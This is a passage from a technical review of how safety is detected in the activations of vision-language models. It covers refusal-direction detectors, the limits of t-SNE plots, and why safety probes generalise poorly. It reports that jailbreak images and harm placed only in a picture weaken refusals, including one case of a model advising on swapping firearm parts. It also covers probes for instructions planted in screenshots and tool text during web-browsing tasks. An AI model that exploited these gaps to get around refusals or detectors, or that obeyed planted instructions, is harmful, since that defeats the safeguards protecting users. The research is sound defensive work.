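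The match was looser for individual prompts. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the cosine between a prompt's own shift and the average shift was 0.68 on average, so the shared direction accounts for at least 46% (0.68 squared) of the squared length of a typical shift. The rest, up to 54%, varies from prompt to prompt. Jailbreak images also caused larger shifts than benign ones at that layer. If the shared direction points towards the "safe" side, unsafe inputs move further that way than safe ones, which narrows the gap between the two classes.

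Subtracting the shared direction at layer 16, scaled to each prompt's own shift, raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9% on 63 jailbreak prompts that the model had refused without an image. A random vector of the same size left the rate at 15.9%, so the effect depended on the direction. Across all 15 combinations of model and layer, the gain averaged 41 percentage points when a keyword test counted refusals, but only 8 when a language model judged them, which already counted most of the original answers as refusals.

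### Following refusal words through the layers

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, avoid training a probe on text and applying it to images. Their detector measures how strongly each layer's activation points towards words that models use when they refuse. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on harmful image–text prompts and collect frequent words from its refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot".
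2. Convert each layer's last-token activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the matrix that normally produces the model's next word. Add any refusal-related tokens among the top five to the list, and repeat until few new ones appear. The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "warning" and "unfortunately".
3. Build a refusal vector $r$ with one entry per vocabulary token, equal to 1 for the listed tokens and 0 for all others.
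4. For a new prompt, compute the cosine between $r$ and the token scores at each layer $l$:

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\lVert z_l \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}, \qquad z_l = h_l W_U$$

Here $h_l$ is the last-token activation and $W_U$ is the matrix from step 2.

To choose the layers, the researchers average $F_l$ over six unsafe and six safe prompts and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Four of the six prompts in each group include an image, so an offset that adds the same amount to $F_l$ for every image would cancel out. They then select the range from the first to the last layer whose difference exceeds the final layer's, which gave layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The detector computes the area under the $F_l$ curve over these layers and flags the prompt if the area exceeds a threshold.

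The choice of layers matters. In a comparison on harmful requests rendered as images, the AUC was 0.83 with the selected layers and 0.64 with all layers.

Jiang and colleagues also traced $F_l$ through the network. For direct harmful requests, the refusal signal was strong with or without a matching image. For indirect jailbreak prompts, it was weaker and peaked later in the network, and it peaked later still when the prompt included a generated picture. Later peaks went with higher attack success rates. The researchers compare reading a picture to interpreting an indirect question, since the model has to interpret either one before it can detect the harm.

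An offset alone does not easily explain the strong signal for direct requests with an image, because it should affect those requests too. How directly the words state the harm seems to matter more than whether an image is present. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the detection AUC was 0.976 when FigStep's harmful requests appeared as text and 0.846 when they appeared as images, which fits this explanation. The safe and unsafe inputs in each test were of the same type, so an offset shared by all inputs in a test would not have changed their ranking. However, the safe prompts differed between the tests, which may account for some of the gap.

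### When the harm is only in the picture

Newer models show a similar weakening. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B using 200 harmless and 200 harmful inputs. Some harmful inputs stated the harm in text alongside a blank image, while others showed it in a generated picture. Harmful and harmless inputs formed separate groups in the final layer, but the inputs with harmful pictures were closer to the harmless group than those with harmful text. All these inputs included an image, so the presence of an image can't explain the difference. However, the evidence comes from a t-SNE plot, where distances between groups are unreliable.

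In a pilot test for *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text stated the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm depended on the image. They then paired prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. Both prompts in a pair had the same unsafe image and the same intent, but one named the harm and the other used innocent wording.

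In a middle layer of each model, the two prompts were close together on an axis for general meaning but far apart on an axis for refusal. The activations for the prompt without explicit wording pointed less towards refusal. Both prompts came with the same picture, so an offset from the image would have moved them equally and can't explain the gap.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of attention to the dangerous part of the image. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention that went to text, while visual tokens with a harmful meaning received only 2.98% of the attention that went to the image. These percentages are hard to compare without knowing what share of the text and of the image the harmful tokens make up. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-token question would get 10%, and an object covering 3% of the picture would get 3%.

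The failures suggest that attention is only part of the problem. Across 200 unsafe answers, Qwen3-VL-8B ignored the dangerous content in 37% and responded to it without treating it as a risk in the other 63%. In one case, it identified a firearm in the picture and then gave advice on swapping its parts instead of refusing.

ShiftDC did not solve this problem. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised the rate of unsafe answers on five of the study's eight test sets. The largest increase, from 56.7% to 86.5%, was on requests whose text and image were each harmless but dangerous in combination. For such requests, a caption may describe the picture accurately without making the danger more explicit.

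Even so, the distinction may partly remain in these cases. Xiao and colleagues subtracted the average activation for image-based requests that the model wrongly answered from the average for explicit harmful text. They added the resulting vector to the activations for the wrongly answered requests and for ordinary visual questions. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma 3 12B, this increased the tendency to refuse much more for the wrongly answered requests than for the ordinary questions. The same vector can have different effects only if the activations already differed, although they may have differed in topic or style rather than in harmfulness.

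## What can a t-SNE plot of activations show, and what can it not?

A t-SNE plot can show that activations with the same label tend to be near neighbours. It cannot show how far apart two classes are, or whether they differ more at one layer than at another. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be easy for a probe to tell apart.

### How t-SNE places the dots

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE), which maps each of $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to a point $y_i$ in the plane.

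The algorithm first turns distances between activations into probabilities. For each activation $i$, it computes how likely $i$ would be to pick $j$ as its neighbour if closer activations were more likely choices:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. Every activation has its own width, and the algorithm searches for the value that gives a chosen perplexity:

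$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours each activation has. If ten activations share the probability equally and the rest get none, the perplexity is 10. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. The search finds a smaller width in dense regions than in sparse ones.

The algorithm then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines a matching similarity for the dots in the plane:

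$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

This formula has much heavier tails than the one for activations, because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances between them. Eleven points can all be the same distance from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Heavy tails allow moderately distant activations to have dots that are very far apart, which lets gaps open between groups. Two dots must be about 10 units apart to be a hundredth as similar as two dots in the same place, whereas a Gaussian formula would require only 2.1 units.

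Finally, the algorithm moves the dots, usually from a random start, to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Class labels play no part in any of these steps. Researchers use them only to colour the finished plot.

### What the plot keeps and what it loses

The divergence heavily penalises placing the dots of two neighbouring activations far apart, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. It penalises placing the dots of two distant activations close together much less, because $p_{ij}$ is tiny. The plot therefore preserves the distances between near neighbours better than larger distances.

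A t-SNE plot can preserve the separation between classes very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by giving each one the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with all 784 pixel values and 5.13% with only the two coordinates from a version of t-SNE.

Other features of the plot are much less reliable. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested the method on artificial data whose structure they knew. In one test, two groups came out about the same size even though one was ten times as spread out as the other, because the widths $\sigma_i$ adapt to local density. In another, one pair of groups was five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 showed this difference well with 50 points per group, but none of the perplexities they tried did so with 200 points per group. They also plotted 500 points of random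 noise, which appeared to form distinct clusters at a perplexity of 2.

Even specialists often misread t-SNE plots. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, and the evidence on what each plotting method is good for, in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They consider t-SNE suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well colour-coded classes separate, which is what safety researchers usually want to know.

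### Why weak and strong clusters can look the same

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that you can't tell from a t-SNE plot how strongly the data cluster.

Suppose there are four activations, two safe and two unsafe. The squared distance is 1 within a class and 2 between classes. Each activation then has one neighbour from its own class and two from the other. With $2\sigma^2 = 1$, the probability that it picks the neighbour from its own class is

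$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e^{-2}} \approx 0.58$$

Now add 100 to every squared distance, so that they are 101 and 102:

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{e^{-101} + 2e^{-102}} = \frac{e^{-100}\, e^{-1}}{e^{-100}\left(e^{-1} + 2e^{-2}\right)} \approx 0.58$$

The factor $e^{-100}$ cancels. The same cancellation happens at every width, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value in both cases. The rest of t-SNE then has identical inputs, so the two plots can differ only because of the random start.

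| | Squared distance within a class | Squared distance between classes | Probability of picking own class | Silhouette coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Second dataset | 101 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Best plot of either | 0 | 1.72 | 0.58 | 1 |

The last row follows from the formula for $q_{ij}$. If the dots of each class coincide and the two classes are $\sqrt{e - 1} \approx 1.31$ apart, the similarities in the plane match those of the data exactly, so the divergence is zero. The best possible plot therefore shows two perfect clusters, even for the second dataset, where points in different classes are only 0.5% farther apart than points in the same class.

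Bergam and colleagues extended this to data of any size. For any dataset with a positive silhouette, they can construct another with a silhouette as close to zero as they like and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 cells. Reducing the dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) first, as is common, makes the match inexact, but in their tests data with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

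In high dimensions, noise acts much like the added constant. If each of an activation's 4,096 numbers contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise adds about 8,192 to the squared distance between any two activations, give or take about 2%. Because t-SNE discounts this shared amount, it can find groups in noisy data, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge as a possible advantage. For the same reason, the gap between two groups in the plot can't be used to measure how different they are.

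Adding a constant to the distances doesn't change their order, however. In both datasets, each activation's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class. If the colours separate cleanly in repeated runs of t-SNE, a nearest-neighbour classifier would probably do well on those activations. The classes may still not be linearly separable. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted a tight group that lay inside a much wider one, and at a perplexity of 50 the outer group became a ring around the inner group, which no straight line could separate from it.

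### When the plot misses real clusters

Overlap in a t-SNE plot is weaker evidence than separation. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) reports five real datasets, with 58,000 to 11 million examples, whose neighbour similarities contained clear clusters that their t-SNE plots didn't show. On the three smallest, varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 and trying two other optimisation algorithms didn't reveal the clusters, even though the algorithms usually reached a lower divergence, the quantity t-SNE minimises. A different plotting method showed the clusters clearly, although its plots had a higher t-SNE divergence. The failures therefore came from t-SNE's objective rather than from poor optimisation.

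Other researchers have proved that t-SNE shows clusters that are round enough and far enough apart. Yang and colleagues checked seven datasets with known clusters against the conditions of one such proof, and none of the datasets met them.

A single extra point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups. When they added one point at the average of the 400, the two clusters disappeared. In high dimensions, the squared distance from the average to a typical point is only about half the squared distance between two typical points. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and received much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to each point's neighbours. They also proved that, at a perplexity of 1, such a point can make clustered data indistinguishable to t-SNE from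 data with no clusters.

This attack is artificial, but a more ordinary situation has a similar result. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers. The first 4,095 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to safety. The last number averages −0.5 for safe examples and 0.5 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A probe that uses only this number makes practically no errors, because its boundary at zero is five standard deviations from both averages.

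The average squared distances are

$$\text{same class: } 4{,}095 \times 2 + 0.02 \approx 8{,}190, \qquad \text{different classes: } 8{,}190 + 1 = 8{,}191$$

A difference in safety adds 1 to the squared distance between two examples, which varies by about 181 from pair to pair for unrelated reasons. About half of each example's near neighbours therefore come from the other class, so the colours mix in the plot whatever the perplexity or starting point. Reducing the data with PCA first would make the separation worse, because PCA would discard the last number, which varies less than any other.

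A probe needs enough data to find this direction. With a few hundred examples, it would do little better than chance because it would fit the noise in the other 4,095 numbers. With about 8,000, a standard linear classifier that accounts for the variance in each direction should reach more than 99% accuracy on new examples, even though the t-SNE plot would still look mixed.

### Safe and unsafe examples, layer by layer

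In their VLM safety paper, Li and colleagues plotted safe and unsafe examples at six layers of the model and took the clear separation at layer 9 as a hint that safety may be a shallow concept. The layer 9 plot supports only the narrower claim that most examples have near neighbours with the same label. It doesn't show what the examples in each class have in common, which could be harmfulness, refusal wording or length.

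Li and colleagues also say the two classes become easier to distinguish in deeper layers. The panels can't establish this, because t-SNE fits each one separately, with its own widths and arrangement of dots. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten, or adding the same constant to all the squared distances, leaves the plot unchanged. If layer A had the squared distances 1 and 2 from the earlier example and layer B had 101 and 102, the two panels would look the same, but the silhouette coefficient would be 0.29 for A and 0.005 for B.

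A striking change from one t-SNE panel to the next doesn't have to reflect a large change in the activations. Bergam and colleagues proved that two datasets whose squared distances differ by less than 1% can have entirely different plots. They found such pairs by changing the distances deliberately, so the effect may be weaker between neighbouring layers of a real model.

A change from thoroughly mixed colours to cleanly separated ones is still informative if it recurs across runs, because it means the near neighbours have changed. Measuring how much they changed requires a number computed from the original activations, such as the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier at each layer. The paper doesn't report this number, or the perplexity, random seed or starting arrangement used for the plots.

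The same limits apply to the plots by Wang and colleagues, which cover six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B, from layer 5 to layer 31. If the colours in such a series separate and then mix again in deeper layers, other differences between the inputs may have grown large enough to determine which points are near neighbours, even if a probe could still detect the distinction. Wang and colleagues also used t-SNE to compare activations before and after their defence method modified them. A wider gap in the later plot would not show that the method had increased the separation in the activations.

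Calculating a score from the plot doesn't help. In the four-point example, the dots have a perfect silhouette score of 1 whichever dataset they come from. Researchers can compare clustering measures between layers only if they compute them on the original activations or on a reduction that preserves distances. This also applies to the layer profile from Fu and colleagues.

### Text inputs and image inputs

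Li and colleagues used a second set of plots to compare inputs with and without images. The panels show last-token activations at layers 5, 15 and 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a different colour for each of two text datasets and one image–text dataset. In all three panels, the dots from the text datasets mix together and lie far from the image–text dots.

These panels show that image–text inputs mostly have other image–text inputs as neighbours at the three layers, but not how large the shift is or whether it grows with depth. The paper describes the gap as "significantly distant", but empty space in a t-SNE plot doesn't measure the distance between activations.

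It is also unclear how much of the grouping comes from the images, because the datasets differ in their text too. Half of the image–text inputs come from SafeBench, which puts the harmful request in the image. In the paper's example, the accompanying question is only a request to fill in an empty numbered list. If the other SafeBench items use the same question, 500 inputs have identical text and could cluster even without the images. The two text datasets both draw on Alpaca, so some mixing between them is expected. Plotting the same questions with and without an image would separate the effect of the image from that of the wording.

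The colours in these panels represent datasets, so the plots do not show whether safe and unsafe inputs remain distinguishable once an image is added. A large gap between text and image–text inputs could appear whether the image shifts every activation by the same vector, which leaves the distances among image–text inputs unchanged, or completely erases the distinction between safe and unsafe inputs.

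### Single attention heads

Zheng and colleagues plotted activations from individual safety heads, the attention heads whose probes did well with only two training examples. Malicious and benign prompts form separate groups in these plots. The paper shows each head's average probe accuracy over 20 runs alongside its plot, which makes the plots easier to interpret.

The probes are the evidence for strong separation here, because they succeeded with so little training data. A t-SNE plot can look the same whether the gap between the classes is large or small. The plots mainly illustrate what the probe accuracies had already established. The researchers also chose the plotted heads for how well they separate the classes, so the plots don't show how well a typical head does.

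Neither the plots nor the accuracies show what the heads respond to. Because the malicious and benign prompts came from different sources, colouring the dots by source instead of by label would give the same picture. Zheng and colleagues note that the two classes differ only in their images. A classifier that used only activations from the vision encoder, which doesn't receive the question, was 92.6% to 94.0% accurate. The groups could therefore reflect the kind of image as easily as whether the prompt is malicious.

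### Checks that make a plot informative

The easiest check is to run t-SNE several times with different random seeds and perplexities. Wattenberg and colleagues ran it five times on points that traced a knot. At a perplexity of 2, the runs produced several different shapes, but at 50 all five were essentially identical. They advise running the algorithm until the points stop moving and keeping the perplexity below the number of points. Jeon and colleagues cite a recommendation to start from a PCA plot instead of random positions.

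Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in choosing the best of several plots, since the aim is to see structure in the data at hand. This is reasonable if "best" means the lowest divergence. But if researchers choose the plot in which safe and unsafe examples look most distinct, they exaggerate the separation. Clusters that appear in every run can also exaggerate it. In the four-point example, every run could show two perfect clusters even though the classes in the second dataset barely differ.

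A second check is to recolour the same dots by topic, length and image source, which requires no new computation. If the groups match the image source as well as they match the safety label, the plot can't show which of the two explains the grouping. If safe and unsafe examples separate within each topic and each source, differences in topic or source can't explain the separation. For plots of responses, it would also help to colour the dots by whether the response opens with an apology.

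A PCA plot projects the same activations onto the two directions in which they vary most, so distances along those directions keep their original scale. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, PCA plots were barely affected by the extra point at the average, and they showed distant outliers that t-SNE had drawn close to the other points. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) cites evidence that PCA is unsuitable for identifying clusters. PCA would also miss the safety signal in the 4,096-number example. Two classes that overlap in both the t-SNE and PCA plots may still be easy to separate.

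Each t-SNE panel should therefore come with the accuracy of a probe that uses the same activations and is tested on examples outside its training set. Li and colleagues' response panels show whole layers, but their probe accuracies are for individual heads, so none of these panels has a matching accuracy.

| Colours in the panel | Held-out accuracy of a linear probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
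| Separate | High | The classes differ enough to determine the near neighbours, though not necessarily in safety |
| Mixed | High | The classes differ, but other variation determines the near neighbours |
| Separate | Near chance | The boundary may be curved, or the probe had too little training data |
| Mixed | Near chance | Neither method found a difference, but a better probe or more data might |

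## Is the probe reading safety, or something that travels with it?

A probe that separates safe from unsafe examples may be detecting harm itself or only a cue that accompanies harm in its training data, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. When researchers test probes on data where one appears without the other, accuracy usually drops, in some cases to almost zero. However, probes trained on many datasets still rank most unfamiliar malicious prompts above harmless ones, so cues specific to one dataset can't explain all of their success.

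### How many examples can a flat boundary separate by luck?

A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, barring coincidences in their positions. Random labels remain easy to fit until the number of examples approaches twice that, and soon after this point a perfect fit becomes almost impossible. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a flat boundary can produce. If $N$ examples get their labels by coin toss, the probability that a probe with $w$ weights can separate them is

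$$P(N, w) = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{w-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

Here $w$ includes the constant term, so it is one more than the number of dimensions. The probability is 1 when $N$ is at most $w$, and one half when $N$ is $2w$.

| Activation | Weights | Always separable up to | Even chance at | Probability for 320 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 129 | 129 examples | 258 examples | about 0.03% |
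| Whole layer | 4,097 | 4,097 examples | 8,194 examples | 100% |

The last column uses 320 examples, the size of the training split in the Multi-Response experiment. It would be surprising for a head probe to fit 320 randomly labeled examples perfectly, but a layer probe can always do so.

A layer probe can fit any labelling of 321 examples, so for any new example, one perfectly fitting boundary would classify it as safe and another as unsafe. In practice, a few hundred examples are often enough because members of a real class tend to lie near each other, which makes real classes easier to learn than random ones. But only accuracy on held-out examples can show whether they are enough for a particular probe.

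Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, demonstrated the problem in the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a probe that took 107,520 numbers per example as input. After they shuffled the training labels, the probe still reached an AUC of 1.000 on its training data. On test examples with the correct labels, its AUC was 0.492, no better than guessing.

Testing on held-out data can reveal that a probe has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on cues found in both the training and the test data. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is a question and every harmless one is a command, a probe can score 100% on held-out prompts by detecting questions.

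### What control tasks measure

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words and memorising each word's label. Most words recur in the test sentences, so memorising works on held-out data too.

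They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it was much better at memorising arbitrary labels. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what the activations encode.

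Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. In safety studies, a small accuracy advantage for an early layer may likewise come from vocabulary.

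A comparable control for safety probes would assign a random label to each topic. If a probe learned these labels as easily as the safety labels, it could have reached its safety accuracy by recognising topics.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks on the grounds that giving words fixed random labels may produce a relatively trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't cleanly isolate what the probe learned by itself.

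A safety probe can have high selectivity without detecting safety if another cue always accompanies the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which is too generous in such cases. Suppose every safe response in a dataset is an apologetic refusal, and no unsafe response contains an apology. A probe that detects only apologies would score 100% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, the highest selectivity possible with two balanced classes, without detecting harm. Revealing this problem requires examples of safe responses without apologies or unsafe responses with them.

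### Text probes on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using only text prompts. They trained linear probes on the last layer's activation at the final prompt token. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on prompts from datasets not used in training.

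The table gives the range of accuracies across the seven models.

| Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The paper reports accuracy drops of 15 to 99 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more on the harmful datasets (56 to 99 points) than on the harmless one (4 to 21 points). The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever their content.

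Each of these test sets contains only one class, so part of the drop could come from a badly placed threshold, as in the transfer from text to images. But a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the worst cases, such as a probe on Gemma-3-27B that flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Such a probe may have relied on grammatical form. If the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the Alpaca prompts mostly commands, it could have learned to treat commands as harmless, even harmful ones.

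Much simpler classifiers also did well on familiar data. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers using only counts of words and short word sequences. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most scored above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore requires no understanding of harm, though this result doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace dangerous words in the harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts correctly still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned instruction patterns, the typical form and phrasing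 of harmful prompts.

The rephrasing result is less conclusive than it looks, because these probes tend to classify any unfamiliar wording as harmless. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would be a control. If the probes stopped flagging those too, the recovery would only show that the probes don't flag new wording.

The other cue was **trigger words**, which are words common in harmful prompts. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts from XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

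Neither cue requires much processing. In the three models where Wang and colleagues compared layers, probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. On AdvBench, these first-layer probes caught only 23% to 33% of the harmful prompts, while probes on the middle layer caught 32% to 46%. High accuracy in an early layer can therefore come with very poor generalisation. Models without instruction tuning gave similar results, so accurate probes are not evidence that safety training created the distinction.

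Three of the models did much better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, classifying 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. So they could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but probes trained on ordinary prompts had not found a form of that distinction that generalized to new datasets.

### How much generalisation can researchers recover?

A probe trained on one harmful dataset can easily learn features specific to that dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless text, holding out one whole dataset at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Across four models, holding out whole datasets lowered the AUC by 8 to 16.5 points.

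Many of the datasets contained only one class, so recognising the source was enough to know the label. After a second network broke the model's activations down into more interpretable features, a separate classifier could use those features to identify a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. However, the gap remained on datasets with both classes, and removing the directions that identify the source didn't close it. Source recognition may therefore be only part of the explanation.

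An AUC of 0.912 is still far better than the results in *False Sense of Security* might suggest. Fomin used more varied training data and reported AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks examples regardless of where the threshold is set.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve generalisation by following the user's message with an instruction to begin the answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activation at the end of this instruction, and the software then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer to the user.

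They tested the method on three models, holding out whole datasets. The table shows the change in average AUC, in percentage points, relative to a probe without added text.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

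In Llama, the AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936. If the AUC on familiar data were 0.996, as in the earlier study of the same model, the instruction would have closed about two fifths of the gap:

$$\frac{0.936 - 0.898}{0.996 - 0.898} \approx 0.39$$

This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different collections of datasets. In Qwen there was little gap left to close.

The labels A and B worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign", even though they don't mention harm, so the gain is unlikely to come from trigger words in the instruction. Naming the classes did help in Llama when the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts was capped at 1%. The share of malicious prompts caught then rose by 19.6 points with "malicious" and "benign" but fell by 8.4 points with A and B.

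The experiment partly answers the criticism that probes can't generalise, but it doesn't show what they detect. David and Fomin point out that their addition is itself an instruction pattern, and they don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness.

### Planted instructions in screenshots

In a VLM, visual features such as a banner or a block of text can also correlate with the label. Li and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 80 recorded web-browsing tasks. In one step of each task, they planted an instruction that the user hadn't given, either in a banner on the screenshot, in the text of the web page or in text returned by a tool. The label "unsafe" means that the input contained a planted instruction, whether or not the model followed it.

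The researchers collected activations at six points in the network, combined them across token positions in five ways, and joined the resulting 30 vectors of 3,584 numbers into one. They used separate logistic regressions for banners, web-page text and tool text to distinguish steps with a planted instruction from clean steps. On 20 held-out tasks, the AUC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for web-page text and 0.771 for tool text.

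The result for banners looks almost perfect. To find out what the probe had detected, the researchers placed three other banners on the same screenshots, with the same position, font and colours:

- scrambled text with the same number of characters as the planted instruction,
- a harmless instruction of similar length,
- a blank coloured box.

They scored these images with the original probe, without retraining it.

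| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of planted instruction against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Blank box | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe gave meaningless text the same high scores as planted instructions, so it must have relied mostly on the presence of text in the banner. A coloured rectangle alone was not enough to produce those scores, since the blank box scored much lower.

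The planted instruction outscored the harmless one on 18 of the 20 screenshots, which could mean that the probe also detects some of the meaning. But scrambling destroys the meaning and didn't lower the scores, so the difference may come from the characters, punctuation and capital letters that the scrambled text shares with the planted instruction. There were only five different harmless instructions. The uncertainty is also large with 20 screenshots, and the 95% interval for the comparison with scrambled text runs from 0.33 to 0.65.

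These controls show what this probe learned, not everything the activations contain. None of the clean training screenshots had the banner, so training did not require the probe to distinguish harmful banner text from harmless banner text. A probe trained to separate planted instructions from matched harmless ones might find a distinction that the original probe did not use.

For instructions planted in text, the researchers built a baseline from four numbers that don't come from the model's activations:

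1. the position of the current step in the task,
2. the total number of steps,
3. the length of the prompt,
4. the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt.

A logistic regression on these numbers had an AUC of 1.000 for both web-page text and tool text, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probe. The perfect score is guaranteed, because the difference in length is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every prompt with added text. A detector in real use could not calculate this difference, since it would have no clean version of the prompt for comparison.

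The baseline shows that length alone can solve the task, but not that the probe used length. Comparing the planted instructions with harmless additions of roughly similar length tests the probe more directly. The planted instructions should have scored higher, but the AUC was only 0.355 for web-page text and 0.362 for tool text. The harmless addition scored higher in 70% of tasks for web-page text and 85% for tool text. The probes had therefore not learned a reliable sign of malicious content from text.

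### Can the image alone give away the label?

The data used for the safety heads had a different problem, because the images largely predicted the label. The table compares Zheng and colleagues' detector with their classifiers that used only activations from LLaVA's vision encoder.

| Source of activations | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 92.6–94.0% | 50.0% |
| Language model, last prompt token | 95.4% | 98.4% |

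On MM-SafetyBench, probes on the language model's activations were at most three percentage points more accurate than a classifier using only the image. High probe accuracy on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the language model has its own representation of safety.

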